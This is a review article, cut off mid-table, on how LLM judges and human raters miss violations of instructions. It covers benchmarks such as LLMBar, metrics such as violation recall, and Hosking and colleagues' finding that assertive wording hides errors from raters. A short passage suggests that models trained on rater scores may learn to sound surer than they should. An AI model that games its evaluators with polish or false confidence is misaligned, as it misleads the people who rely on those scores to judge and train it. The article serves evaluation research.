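# How Reviewers and LLM Judges Miss Violations of the Original Instructions

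## What a reviewer can check and how missed violations are measured

People or other language models review much of the text that large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write in reply to instructions. An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves a model's outputs. Developers turned to LLM judges because human review is slow and costly, and most open-ended requests have no single right answer for a program to match.

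Most instructions contain several constraints, which are requirements such as a length, a format, a topic to cover or a word to avoid. An output either meets a constraint or violates it, and leaving out something required counts as a violation. Reviewers sometimes approve outputs that contain violations, and a popular explanation is that they check whether a text is coherent but not whether it does what the user asked for. This explanation fits some reviewers much better than others. Testing it requires carefully defining what the reviewer sees, which question the reviewer answers, and how missed violations are counted.

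### How reviewers deliver a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two most common formats for LLM judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and scores may shift when the judge model changes. In either format, the judge can also be given a reference answer to compare against.

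People judge replies in the same formats. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues launched, a user asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the reply they prefer. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

A further format splits quality into dimensions and asks for a score on each. It comes from human evaluation, and *SummEval* is the usual reference point. For *SummEval* (2020), crowd workers and experts read a news article and then rated summaries of it on four dimensions:

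- fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and well written
- coherence: whether the sentences fit together as a whole
- consistency: whether the facts match those in the article
- relevance: whether the summary contains the important points and only those

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the same four definitions into a prompt for an LLM judge. A reader can score fluency and coherence from the summary alone but needs the article to score consistency and relevance. None of the four covers an instruction about the summary itself, such as "use at most 50 words", so a 200-word summary could in principle get full marks on all of them.

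LLM judges also may not assess criteria separately, even when they score them separately. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that they often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, and substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt. It also compares three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval's fluency ratings. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, one used its own definition, and the third used the original wording with a confusing addition, so their fluency scores may not measure the same thing.

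Judges' verdicts are used in leaderboards (public rankings of models), release checks and training. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and the University of Cambridge, notes that estimates of how often a model misbehaves go straight into release decisions, and those estimates come from judges. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues for such checks because they reveal problems before users meet them. In training, pairwise verdicts supply the preference data that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, while single scores matter more for reward modelling and for grading against a rubric, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026). A reward model is trained to score outputs, usually to steer the training of another model, and a rubric is a set of written grading criteria for a task. An error in a training reward is arguably worse than one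 in a leaderboard, which misinforms readers, because the next model learns from it.

### Coherence and compliance

A reader can judge an output's coherence, in the broad sense of fluency and internal consistency, from the output alone, but needs the instructions to judge whether the output complies with them.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, give a compact example. Their benchmark is a meta-evaluation, meaning a test of the judge itself against trusted labels. One of its instructions calls for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The candidate answer is:

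> Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree.

The text is well written, with exactly two grammatical sentences and images that belong together. But "near", "lone" and "tree" each contain an "e", so the human labels are "yes" for the sentence count, "no" for avoiding the letter and "yes" for the grammar. The text meets two of the three constraints but fails the one that mattered most to the user, which was to avoid "e".

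Rewriting the answer more elegantly would not help, because the problem is that the text doesn't follow the request. Lee and colleagues include a paraphrase in which the sunlight "shimmers" on a "tranquil" pond. It reads as well as the original but fails in the same way, and it contains one more "e".

A few lines of code could catch this violation. Many other constraints are harder to check automatically, such as whether the tone is polite, whether the report covers the required points, or whether the answer stays faithful to the source. Developers need a reviewer for these.

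### Three ways to miss a violation

Suppose a pipeline approves the pond-and-fox answer. There are at least three explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

The reviewer may never have seen the instruction. For example, Microsoft's *general purpose evaluators*, a set of ready-made LLM judges for developers, include a fluency check whose only required input is the response. The judge scores the response from 1 to 5, and by default a score of 3 or higher passes. Even a very capable judge couldn't find the forbidden letter if it saw only the response, because it wouldn't know the letter was forbidden.

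Leaving the user's query out of the fluency check is not a flaw in the product, because Microsoft presents that check as a measure of writing quality. The coherence check does receive the query, because Microsoft's definition of coherence includes addressing the question directly. Microsoft also supplies separate evaluators for relevance and task adherence. A pass on the fluency check alone does not show that the response did what the user asked.

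Human studies have used the same restriction on purpose. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) had annotators judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries, but not their content or overall quality, because judging those requires the source document. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Chiang and Lee had English teachers and several LLMs rate short stories. Three questions, on grammar, cohesion and enjoyment, required only the story. For the fourth, the raters also saw the writing prompt and judged how relevant the story was to it.

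Of the LLMs for which Chiang and Lee computed correlations, the strongest, text-davinci-003, agreed with the teachers most on relevance. Its rank correlations there were 0.38 for human-written stories and 0.43 for machine-written ones, against 0.12 to 0.22 on the other three questions. Chiang and Lee suggest that relevance is fairly straightforward to rate because the rater only has to look for the prompt's content in the story. Staying on topic is a coarse form of compliance, though, and is little evidence that a story avoids a forbidden letter.

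A second possibility is that the reviewer saw the instruction but was asked only for one score or preference for the whole output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt. The judge rates a response to a user's query from 0 to 100 after considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and it must return a single integer with no explanation. A careful judge could well take off points for the letter "e" under helpfulness or completeness. But the prompt never singles out the constraint, and a reader can't tell from a score of 78 whether the judge thought the violation was minor or never noticed it.

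The same thing happens in MT-bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues. One of its writing tasks asks the model to rewrite a travel blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A, which is easy to check. Single-answer grading gives the reply one score out of 10. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one metric, and they recommend separating them.

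The remaining possibility is that the reviewer faces the exact question and still gets it wrong. Lee and colleagues test for this with per-constraint assessment, in which judges give a separate verdict on each constraint. The judges receive the instruction, the answer and a checklist that restates each constraint as a yes-or-no question (the benchmark also allows "partial" as a verdict). Lee and colleagues explicitly instruct the judges in the prompt not to give credit for fluency or style where a constraint fails, but the judges still pass some constraints that the answer broke.

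A judge can make such errors even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could approve a wrong answer to an elementary maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answer it was shown misled it. Current models are far stronger at maths, so this example illustrates how a judge can be misled but doesn't measure how well today's judges perform.

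### Counting the misses

To measure how often a judge misses violations, researchers need trusted labels for each constraint and a way to compare the judge's verdicts with them. The choice of measure matters a great deal because the model meets most of the constraints in most answers.

In an invented example, a set of answers must meet 100 constraints and breaks 15 of them. That is close to the share in MCJudgeBench, where 98 of 653 constraints are labeled "no" or "partial". The judge flags 5 of the 15 violations and also flags 2 constraints that the answers met. It is right about 5 violations and 83 met constraints, so its accuracy is 88%.

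Violation recall is the share of real violations that a reviewer flags. This judge flags 5 of 15, or 33%, and misses the other 10. A false alarm is a met constraint that a reviewer flags as broken. This judge raises 2, so 5 of its 7 flags, or 71%, are correct.

Violation F1, which some papers call negative F1, is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, an average that stays low if either one is low. It equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 10 / (10 + 2 + 10), or about 0.45. The same calculation for the met constraints gives 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of every label class's F1 score, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Here it is 0.69.

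Three other imaginary judges make the behaviour of these measures easier to see.

| Judge | Accuracy | Violation recall | False alarms | Violation F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5 violations and 2 met constraints | 88% | 33% | 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Approves everything | 85% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Flags 12 violations and 12 met constraints | 85% | 80% | 12 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Flags everything | 15% | 100% | 85 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

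A judge that approves everything has the same accuracy as one that catches four violations in five, and both have lower accuracy than the judge that misses two thirds of them. A judge can also reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall should be reported with the number of false alarms.

Real judges produce the same pattern. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 labelled items, 83 of which were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations with 85% accuracy, and the second caught 57% with 90% accuracy. The second also had higher violation F1 and macro-F1, because it raised fewer false alarms (69 against 133). So F1 does not settle which judge is better either. No formula can determine whether catching 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

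Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of violation recall and the share of met constraints that the judge correctly passes. Unlike F1, it does not change with the proportion of violations in the test set. Their argument is based on the use of judges to compare models. The violation rate a judge reports is its recall times the true rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of constraints that were met. The judge in the invented case would report 7% when the true rate is 15%, and about 4% for a better model that breaks only 5% of its constraints. The true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to about three, which can be hard to distinguish from noise on a modest test set.

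### Why agreement with people can hide the gap

Researchers seldom test judges by violation recall. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the traditional tests check whether the judge gives the higher score to the answer that people (or GPT-4) preferred, and whether its scores correlate with trusted ratings. In the best-known result of this kind, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-bench votes in which neither side declared a tie, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

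Those numbers show that GPT-4 could stand in for a human voter, but not whether either of them checked the constraints. If two people and an LLM judge all read the pond-and-fox answer for quality and approve it, they agree perfectly with a violation recall of zero. Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory to make the general point that correlation with an existing measure supports a new one only if the existing measure is valid, and that human ratings of generated text often rest on vague or missing definitions.

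Easy cases also raise average agreement. In the MT-bench data, GPT-4 and the experts agreed about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. When one answer is clearly worse, judges pick the other, and their agreement doesn't show whether both answers broke a constraint.

Even where people judged the right thing, raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because it can be high for a judge that misses most violations if violations are rare. The two are the same calculation when the human label is treated as the truth, which is how *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines "exact match". In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 LLMs judge feedback on faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled some of the feedback as valid or invalid. The task concerns correctness, not compliance, but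 the same arithmetic applies. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge at exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. Its agreement was therefore roughly 82%, so a developer choosing by agreement would have passed it over.

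Repeating the test does not reveal missed violations, because a judge that approves everything would give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* documents judges that give almost identical verdicts from run to run while strongly favouring whichever answer comes first.

Human labels remain the best standard available, as long as the annotators answered the question at issue. Lee and colleagues had three annotators label the same tenth of MCJudgeBench constraint by constraint. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Researchers can use labels like these to identify a judge's misses, but readers can see them only if they are reported separately from its successes.

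## Polished answers that ignore the instruction in LLMBar

Votes like those in MT-bench record which reply people preferred, which is partly a matter of taste. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this subjectivity in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which introduces LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in better prose or with more detail. The judge has to pick the answer that follows the instruction, so a judge that favors polish should do badly.

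A hundred of the pairs are "natural". Zeng and colleagues drew them from existing collections of human preferences and repaired or discarded every pair in which neither answer was objectively better. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. The first answer was a question about having lunch, the second was a question about attending a meeting, and the lunch question was labelled as better in the original collection.

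Two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data each judged a sample of 80 pairs from the whole LLMBar benchmark. They picked the same answer 94% of the time, more often than the MT-bench experts did.

### Building the adversarial pairs

The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that Zeng and colleagues designed the wrong answer to mislead a judge. They used four methods.

The largest group, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs of answers. Each pair was built from an instruction and a second one, found by searching a dataset, that resembled the first but asked for something different. The right answer responded to the first instruction and usually came from a weak model, LLaMA-7B. The wrong answer was the dataset's own reply to the second instruction, written by a stronger model or, in one dataset, by a person.

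One instruction in this group reads "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The neighbouring instruction is about how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. LLaMA-7B incorrectly replied 144, so Zeng and colleagues changed the reply to the correct answer, 96, with no explanation. The competing answer explains in two sentences that you multiply the side by itself twice, and that a cube with side s therefore has a surface area of 6s². The explanation is muddled (a side multiplied by itself twice gives the volume), but the formula is correct, and the answer looks more thorough than a bare number. However, it never uses the given side length, so the user would still have to do the calculation.

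For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the second instruction, often by just swapping a phrase in the original for a related one, and ChatGPT answered it. For example, a user who asks what "smaller fish to fry" means gets a fluent explanation of "bigger fish to fry".

For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 received the real instruction and tried to write an answer that looked helpful but wasn't. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, so this group is small. Zeng and colleagues wrote the last 46 pairs, called Manual, by hand. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer is a single line about an independence referendum. The wrong answer describes where Catalonia was located on that date, then its culture, economy and independence movement, but never mentions the vote.

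### Why ChatGPT scored below chance

Zeng and colleagues then kept only the candidate pairs that were difficult for ChatGPT. Four ChatGPT judges compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. The researchers discarded a pair if most of its verdicts were correct, then did a final round of manual checks and edits on the rest.

This filter largely determines ChatGPT's score on the finished benchmark. Every surviving pair had at most four right verdicts out of eight, so before the manual edits, ChatGPT's accuracy on these pairs in the filtering runs could not exceed 50%, however well it did on the full set of candidates. In the test itself, with a plain prompt, ChatGPT picked the right answer in 79.0% of natural pairs and 32.0% of adversarial ones. Because of the filter, the 32.0% does not show how often ChatGPT prefers polished answers that ignore the instruction.

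The filter probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat wasn't used in the filtering, yet it scored 32.6%. Two reward models, and a similar model trained to choose between two answers, scored between 31% and 38%. Guessing would score 50%, so something about the wrong answers misled these models too. Models with similar training may share weaknesses, in which case filtering against ChatGPT also selects pairs that mislead similar models. The adversarial scores are therefore better for comparing judges and prompts than for estimating how often a judge errs in ordinary use.

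### What a change of prompt did for GPT-4

GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, chose the right output in 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of adversarial ones when the prompt asked only which output was better for the instruction. Zeng and colleagues then tried several additions to the prompt.

The simplest was a short list of rules. The first is to prioritise executing the instruction precisely over helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The second is that an output should contain exactly what the instruction requires, and the third is to avoid bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

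Two further additions require preparation from the judge. For self-generated criteria, the judge first writes up to three questions about the particular instruction. Given "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 wrote questions about whether the output has exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it leaves out anything extra. For a self-generated reference, the judge answers the instruction itself and then compares both candidates with its own answer. (References that people write are a separate matter, which comes up later in connection with HREF.)

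The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The adversarial column is the plain average of the four groups to its right.

| Prompt | Natural | Adversarial | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 94.5 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
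| Rules and criteria | 93.0 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 |
| Rules and reference | 95.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 |
| Rules, criteria and reference | 96.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |

The best prompt beats the plain one by 9.7 points on adversarial pairs, and the rules alone account for 7.7 of those points. GPT-4 could evidently tell which answer followed the instruction in many of the pairs it got wrong with the plain prompt. That prompt asked which answer was better without defining "better", and GPT-4 sometimes chose the fuller or smoother answer. So a good part of its apparent failure to notice violations came from a badly posed question.

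There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that split. Zeng and colleagues tested criteria and references only on top of the rules, so either might have produced much of the same gain without the rules. They also tested the rules only as a set, so we can't tell how much the first one contributed. The biggest improvement was in Neighbor, where the wrong answer responds to a different request, and the second rule might help there as much as the first.

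On GPTOut, criteria lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 73.4%, below even the plain prompt. Each of the 47 pairs was judged in both orders, so the drop amounts to four verdicts and could easily be noise. One pair suggests how criteria might lower accuracy. The instruction is "Make up a nickname for me." One answer asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the other offers the nickname "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues count the first as right because the second is useless. A judge that checks whether the output contains a nickname would choose the second, with some justification.

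Rules also did not help ChatGPT, whose accuracy went from 32.0% to 30.6%. Criteria raised it to 37.3%, and criteria plus a reference raised it to 38.9%.

When GPT-4 had to explain its view before choosing, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the superficially better answer even more strongly in these explanations, which is the study's most direct sign that polish itself was the problem. The effect remained when GPT-4 scored each answer separately from 0 to 9. It put the right one ahead 74.0% of the time with the plain prompt and 80.8% with the rules, counting ties as half right.

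### When the judge has to do some work

Zeng and colleagues also built some harder sets, where the rules were not enough. One contains 89 pairs with explicit requirements about words or letters, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter "f". They started from existing pairs of answers and searched for a requirement that the weaker model's answer happened to meet and the more polished answer broke. They then added that requirement to the instruction, with a note that it mattered more than the quality of the response.

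Here both the instruction and the judge's prompt made the priority clear, yet GPT-4 still got only 46.6% right. Adding criteria and a reference raised that to 55.6%, barely better than chance. GPT-4 presumably struggled with the checking, since it had to count words or find letters and could not rely on a general impression of which answer was on task.

In a test of addition in base 9, one answer solved the sum correctly, and the other solved it in base 10 while claiming to use base 9. With the rules alone, GPT-4 preferred the correct answer only 21.3% of the time. With criteria and a reference as well, it did so 93.5% of the time, so these additions can be worth far more than a point or two. They add little on most LLMBar pairs, where the judge can see the mismatch once it knows to look, but they can matter more than anything else in the prompt when the problem needs working out.

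All of these scores are history. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and nobody should use them to choose a judge today.

### What newer judges and other prompts showed

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 38 language models, using LLMBar's rules as the standard prompt. OpenAI's o1-mini did best on adversarial pairs with 88.6%, followed by GPT-4o with 84.5% and the largest open model, Llama-3.1-405B, with 83.1%.

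Among the weaker models, Llama-2-7B scored 42.5% on natural pairs and 49.5% on adversarial ones, so it was more or less guessing. The larger Llama-2-70B scored 80.0% on natural pairs and 32.4% on adversarial ones. One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise good writing before good writing can mislead it, and that only a stronger model can also detect when a well-written answer answers a different question. The ChatGPT filter may exaggerate Llama-2-70B's low adversarial score, since it removed the pairs that a mid-level judge got right.

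Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the judging prompts from three public leaderboards. All three did worse than LLMBar's rules on adversarial pairs and better on MT-bench:

| Judging prompt, with GPT-4o | LLMBar adversarial | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's rules | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| ArenaHard | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 83.7% |

Under the AlpacaEval prompt, the judge picks the best output from a human perspective. On that evidence, a developer who tunes a judging prompt to agree with human votes may make the judge worse at catching departures from the instruction. The ArenaHard and WildBench prompts also show that a reference answer or a checklist doesn't guarantee that the judge checks compliance. With ArenaHard, the judge writes its own answer first, and with WildBench, it gets a checklist for each task, but under both prompts it then considers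 general quality as well.

The clearest case is a method that has the judge consider five aspects of quality before deciding: text quality, richness of information, the user's intention, accuracy, and completeness of instruction following. Averaged over 25 open models, this lowered accuracy on adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 40.8%, or to 42.3% when the judge analysed the aspects in a separate step. The separate-step version was also the best of all 15 methods on natural pairs and on MT-bench. The prompt for the final decision still included LLMBar's rules, but compliance was now only one of five aspects. Another aspect encouraged rich detail, which conflicts with the rule against giving more than the user asked for. Splitting up an assessment evidently helps a judge check compliance only if the parts are the constraints themselves.

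Self-generated criteria and references again brought modest gains. Across the same 25 models, average adversarial accuracy rose to 56.2% with criteria, 57.5% with a reference, and 58.3% with both. PRePair, in which the judge critiques each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average at 61.8%. Weaker judges gained the most. The best method added 18.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 for Llama-3.1-405B, although choosing the best of 14 alternatives after seeing the results inflates both gains. Reasoning before the verdict made almost no difference on average (53.6%), so the harm that Zeng and colleagues saw with GPT-4 is not a general rule.

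Liu and colleagues read through the errors of Llama-3-70B, a fairly strong judge, and found three recurring patterns. The model favoured answers with a positive tone or a professional layout, overlooked context that the question did not emphasise, and miscounted. Only the first pattern involves polish, and the other two can lead a judge to miss violations in plain answers too.

### Whether the fault is cured

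*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMBar as "approaching saturation", meaning that strong judges score too close to the top for it to separate them. On the adversarial pairs, Gemini-3-Flash reached 88.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1%, GLM-4.6 86.8% and GPT-5-mini 85.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 88.1%, while its predecessors in 2023 scored below 40%.

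The top score is almost the same as o1-mini's in 2024, even though models improved a great deal in between. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ. Some of the remaining errors may be on pairs like the nickname one, where the label is debatable. The human ceiling is also imprecise. Experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%), which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The remaining gap could be a real weakness in the judges or mostly noise in the benchmark.

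Still, going from 73% to 88% is real progress on one particular error. A strong judge now seldom prefers a polished answer to the wrong question, at least when its prompt tells it to prioritize following the instruction. Wen and colleagues' judging prompt did so, as did the standard prompt in *ReIFE*, so neither result shows how a recent judge behaves when simply asked which answer is better.

The error is also crude. In Neighbor and GPTInst, which make up 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer usually responds to a different instruction. The instructions average about 27 words, and many contain a single request. Noticing that an answer about "bigger fish" doesn't explain "smaller fish" is not much harder than checking that it stays on topic. Many violations in practice are harder to notice because the answer does the right task and breaks only one of several requirements.

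Wen and colleagues found that the same judges' scores spread out again on other tests. On IFBench, a 2025 set of 444 pairs that focuses on explicit constraints, Gemini-3-Flash scored 80.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 67.8% and GLM-4.6 61.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2 fell from 88.1% to 62.8%. GPT-4o labeled IFBench without human verification, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. But noisy labels alone seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap between three judges with nearly equal LLMBar scores, and Wen and colleagues' own benchmark, which people labeled, is harder still. LLMBar is now too easy to be a useful test of strong judges, and judges that do well on it still miss violations.

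LLMBar's format also makes the task easier than most review work. One answer in every pair is right, so a judge can find the violation by looking at where the two differ. A judge that scores the answers separately can't compare them this way, but it still succeeds whenever the right answer gets the higher score. If it gives the right answer 8 and the wrong one 7, that counts as a success, even though a pipeline that approves everything above 6 would approve both.

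## What human raters overlook in fluent answers

The researchers who labelled LLMBar knew that one answer in every pair departed from the instruction. The paid raters whose scores developers use to compare and train models usually get no such warning. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that some errors barely lower the overall score these raters give, and that raters miss other errors altogether, especially when the answer sounds confident.

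### Errors that barely lower the score

Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they considered important. A different group marked the same texts for ten types of error, with a yes or no for each. Four of the ten depend on the request:

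- inconsistency: the text misrepresents or changes information in the request
- relevance: the text goes off topic or adds irrelevant information
- formatting: the text breaks a format or length requirement
- refusal: the text declines a reasonable request

The other six were factual errors, self-contradiction, repetition, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and overstepping a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call.

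Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each error mattered. The regression predicts a text's overall score from its errors, and each error's weight is the number of points it takes off. A penalty on the size of the weights shrinks them, so errors that explain little get a weight of zero.

Six error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. An answer could therefore change the information the user supplied and lose only a little of its score.

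The four error types that dropped out were also the rarest, and Lasso's penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. In the usual form of Lasso, with the penalty setting used here, an error found in a share p of the texts loses about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)) points of weight, considered on its own. An error in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by more than a full point to get any weight, so we can't conclude from the missing weights that raters ignore harmful content and bad grammar. Factual errors and inconsistency each appeared in about 6% of texts, where the penalty removes only about 0.2 points. Rarity therefore doesn't explain their low weights well, especially as refusals were rarer still, at about 2%.

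The raters who gave the overall scores may have noticed these errors and forgiven them, or they may never have looked for them. They earned £0.30 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on a prompt and two texts. Error markers earned twice as much per pair, and only they had instructions to look facts up.

The raters who marked errors also gave an overall score after going through the list, so comparing them with raters who had no list is a rough test of a checklist. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than did the scores of raters without the list. Raters without the list put Falcon 40B first with 3.79, although it had the most formatting and relevance errors. With the list, Falcon fell to 3.66, and MPT 30B, which had the fewest of both, came first with 3.77.

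The gaps between the two models are small, and part of the stronger correlation may arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. A rater who disliked a text could have marked more errors and also scored it lower. Still, at least some of the low weights probably come from raters not checking.

People rarely miss it when a text answers a completely different request. Hosking and colleagues mixed in such texts as an attention check, and raters scored them below the text beside them over 97% of the time. LLMBar's test was harder because the second request resembled the first. The raters also marked the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impression of the whole text influences their verdict on each error.

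### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to write cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple words, or in complex technical language. Including a baseline with no such instruction, this produced 1,500 outputs for crowdworkers to check.

A change of tone can also change the content. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model in the cautious setting replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. The crowd's labels alone therefore couldn't show whether confident answers contained fewer errors or raters just missed more of them, so the three authors labelled 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

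The table gives the percentage of outputs with each error, first according to the crowd and then according to the authors. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% in the cautious setting.

| Tone | Inconsistency | Factual error | Relevance | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.0 / 15.2 | 4.3 / 20.3 | 6.3 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Cautious | 8.5 / 14.6 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
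| Assertive | 2.6 / 19.3 | 2.2 / 24.6 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Simple words | 4.1 / 16.7 | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.1 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 3.3 |
| Complex language | 2.4 / 10.2 | 4.4 / 18.6 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 3.4 |

The crowd flagged inconsistencies in 8.5% of cautious outputs but only 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%. Even if every output the crowd flagged was a real error, it caught at most about 58% of the inconsistent outputs in the cautious tone, 33% at baseline and 13% in the assertive tone. Complex language had no comparable effect, since the crowd caught at most about 25% with both simple and complex wording.

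These raters were asked specifically about inconsistency and still missed most of it. Separate questions can keep an overall score from hiding the errors raters notice, but raters can still miss errors they are asked about.

The exact figures are uncertain. The authors' percentages fit samples of only 48 to 60 outputs per tone. At that size, 14.6% is 7 outputs and 19.3% is 11, so the apparent rise in true errors could easily be chance. The authors also knew what the experiment was about. The crowd's label for each output was the raters' most common verdict, so an error that only one of four raters spotted was not counted. But none of this easily explains why the crowd reported fewer errors in assertive outputs when the authors did not.

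Formatting, the error type closest to an explicit constraint, shows the opposite pattern. The crowd reported more formatting errors than the authors did at baseline and in both the cautious and assertive tones, and tone had no significant effect on the crowd's estimates. But raters had little to check, because the template for news articles just asked for a summary, the one for how-to questions began "Can you tell me", and neither set a word limit or required a format. The experiment therefore shows that people miss distortions of the user's material, but provides almost no evidence on whether they would miss a broken word limit or a forbidden letter.

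Answers that raters perceived as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although it is unclear which causes which. If raters reward confidence and miss the errors it hides, a model trained on their scores could learn to sound surer than it should. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

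### The older lesson from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation ran into a similar problem long before chatbots. Their standard method asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5 on fluency and on adequacy. Fluency was how good the English (or other target language) was, and adequacy was how much of a reference translation's meaning survived. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that the two scores correlated so highly that the distinction might not be real, and concluded that people seem to have a hard time separating fluency from adequacy.

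A high correlation between fluency and adequacy scores doesn't prove this, because translations in 2007 were often garbled, and garbled sentences convey little meaning. Raters' disagreement about the same sentence is better evidence that the scales were hard to use. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. It rose to 0.37 when they ranked whole sentences and 0.54 when they ranked translations of a short highlighted phrase. Ranking phrases was also faster, taking 11 seconds per phrase, compared with 26 seconds to score a sentence on both scales.

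*RankME* (2018) tested whether asking for the scores separately helps. Crowd workers rated sentences that computer systems had written from a structured list of facts, scoring informativeness (whether the sentence contained all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality. In one condition, each worker rated all three together. In the other, each rating was a separate task, and workers judging naturalness didn't see the facts. The table shows the correlations on an ordinary six-point scale.

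| Ratings compared | Rated together | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 |

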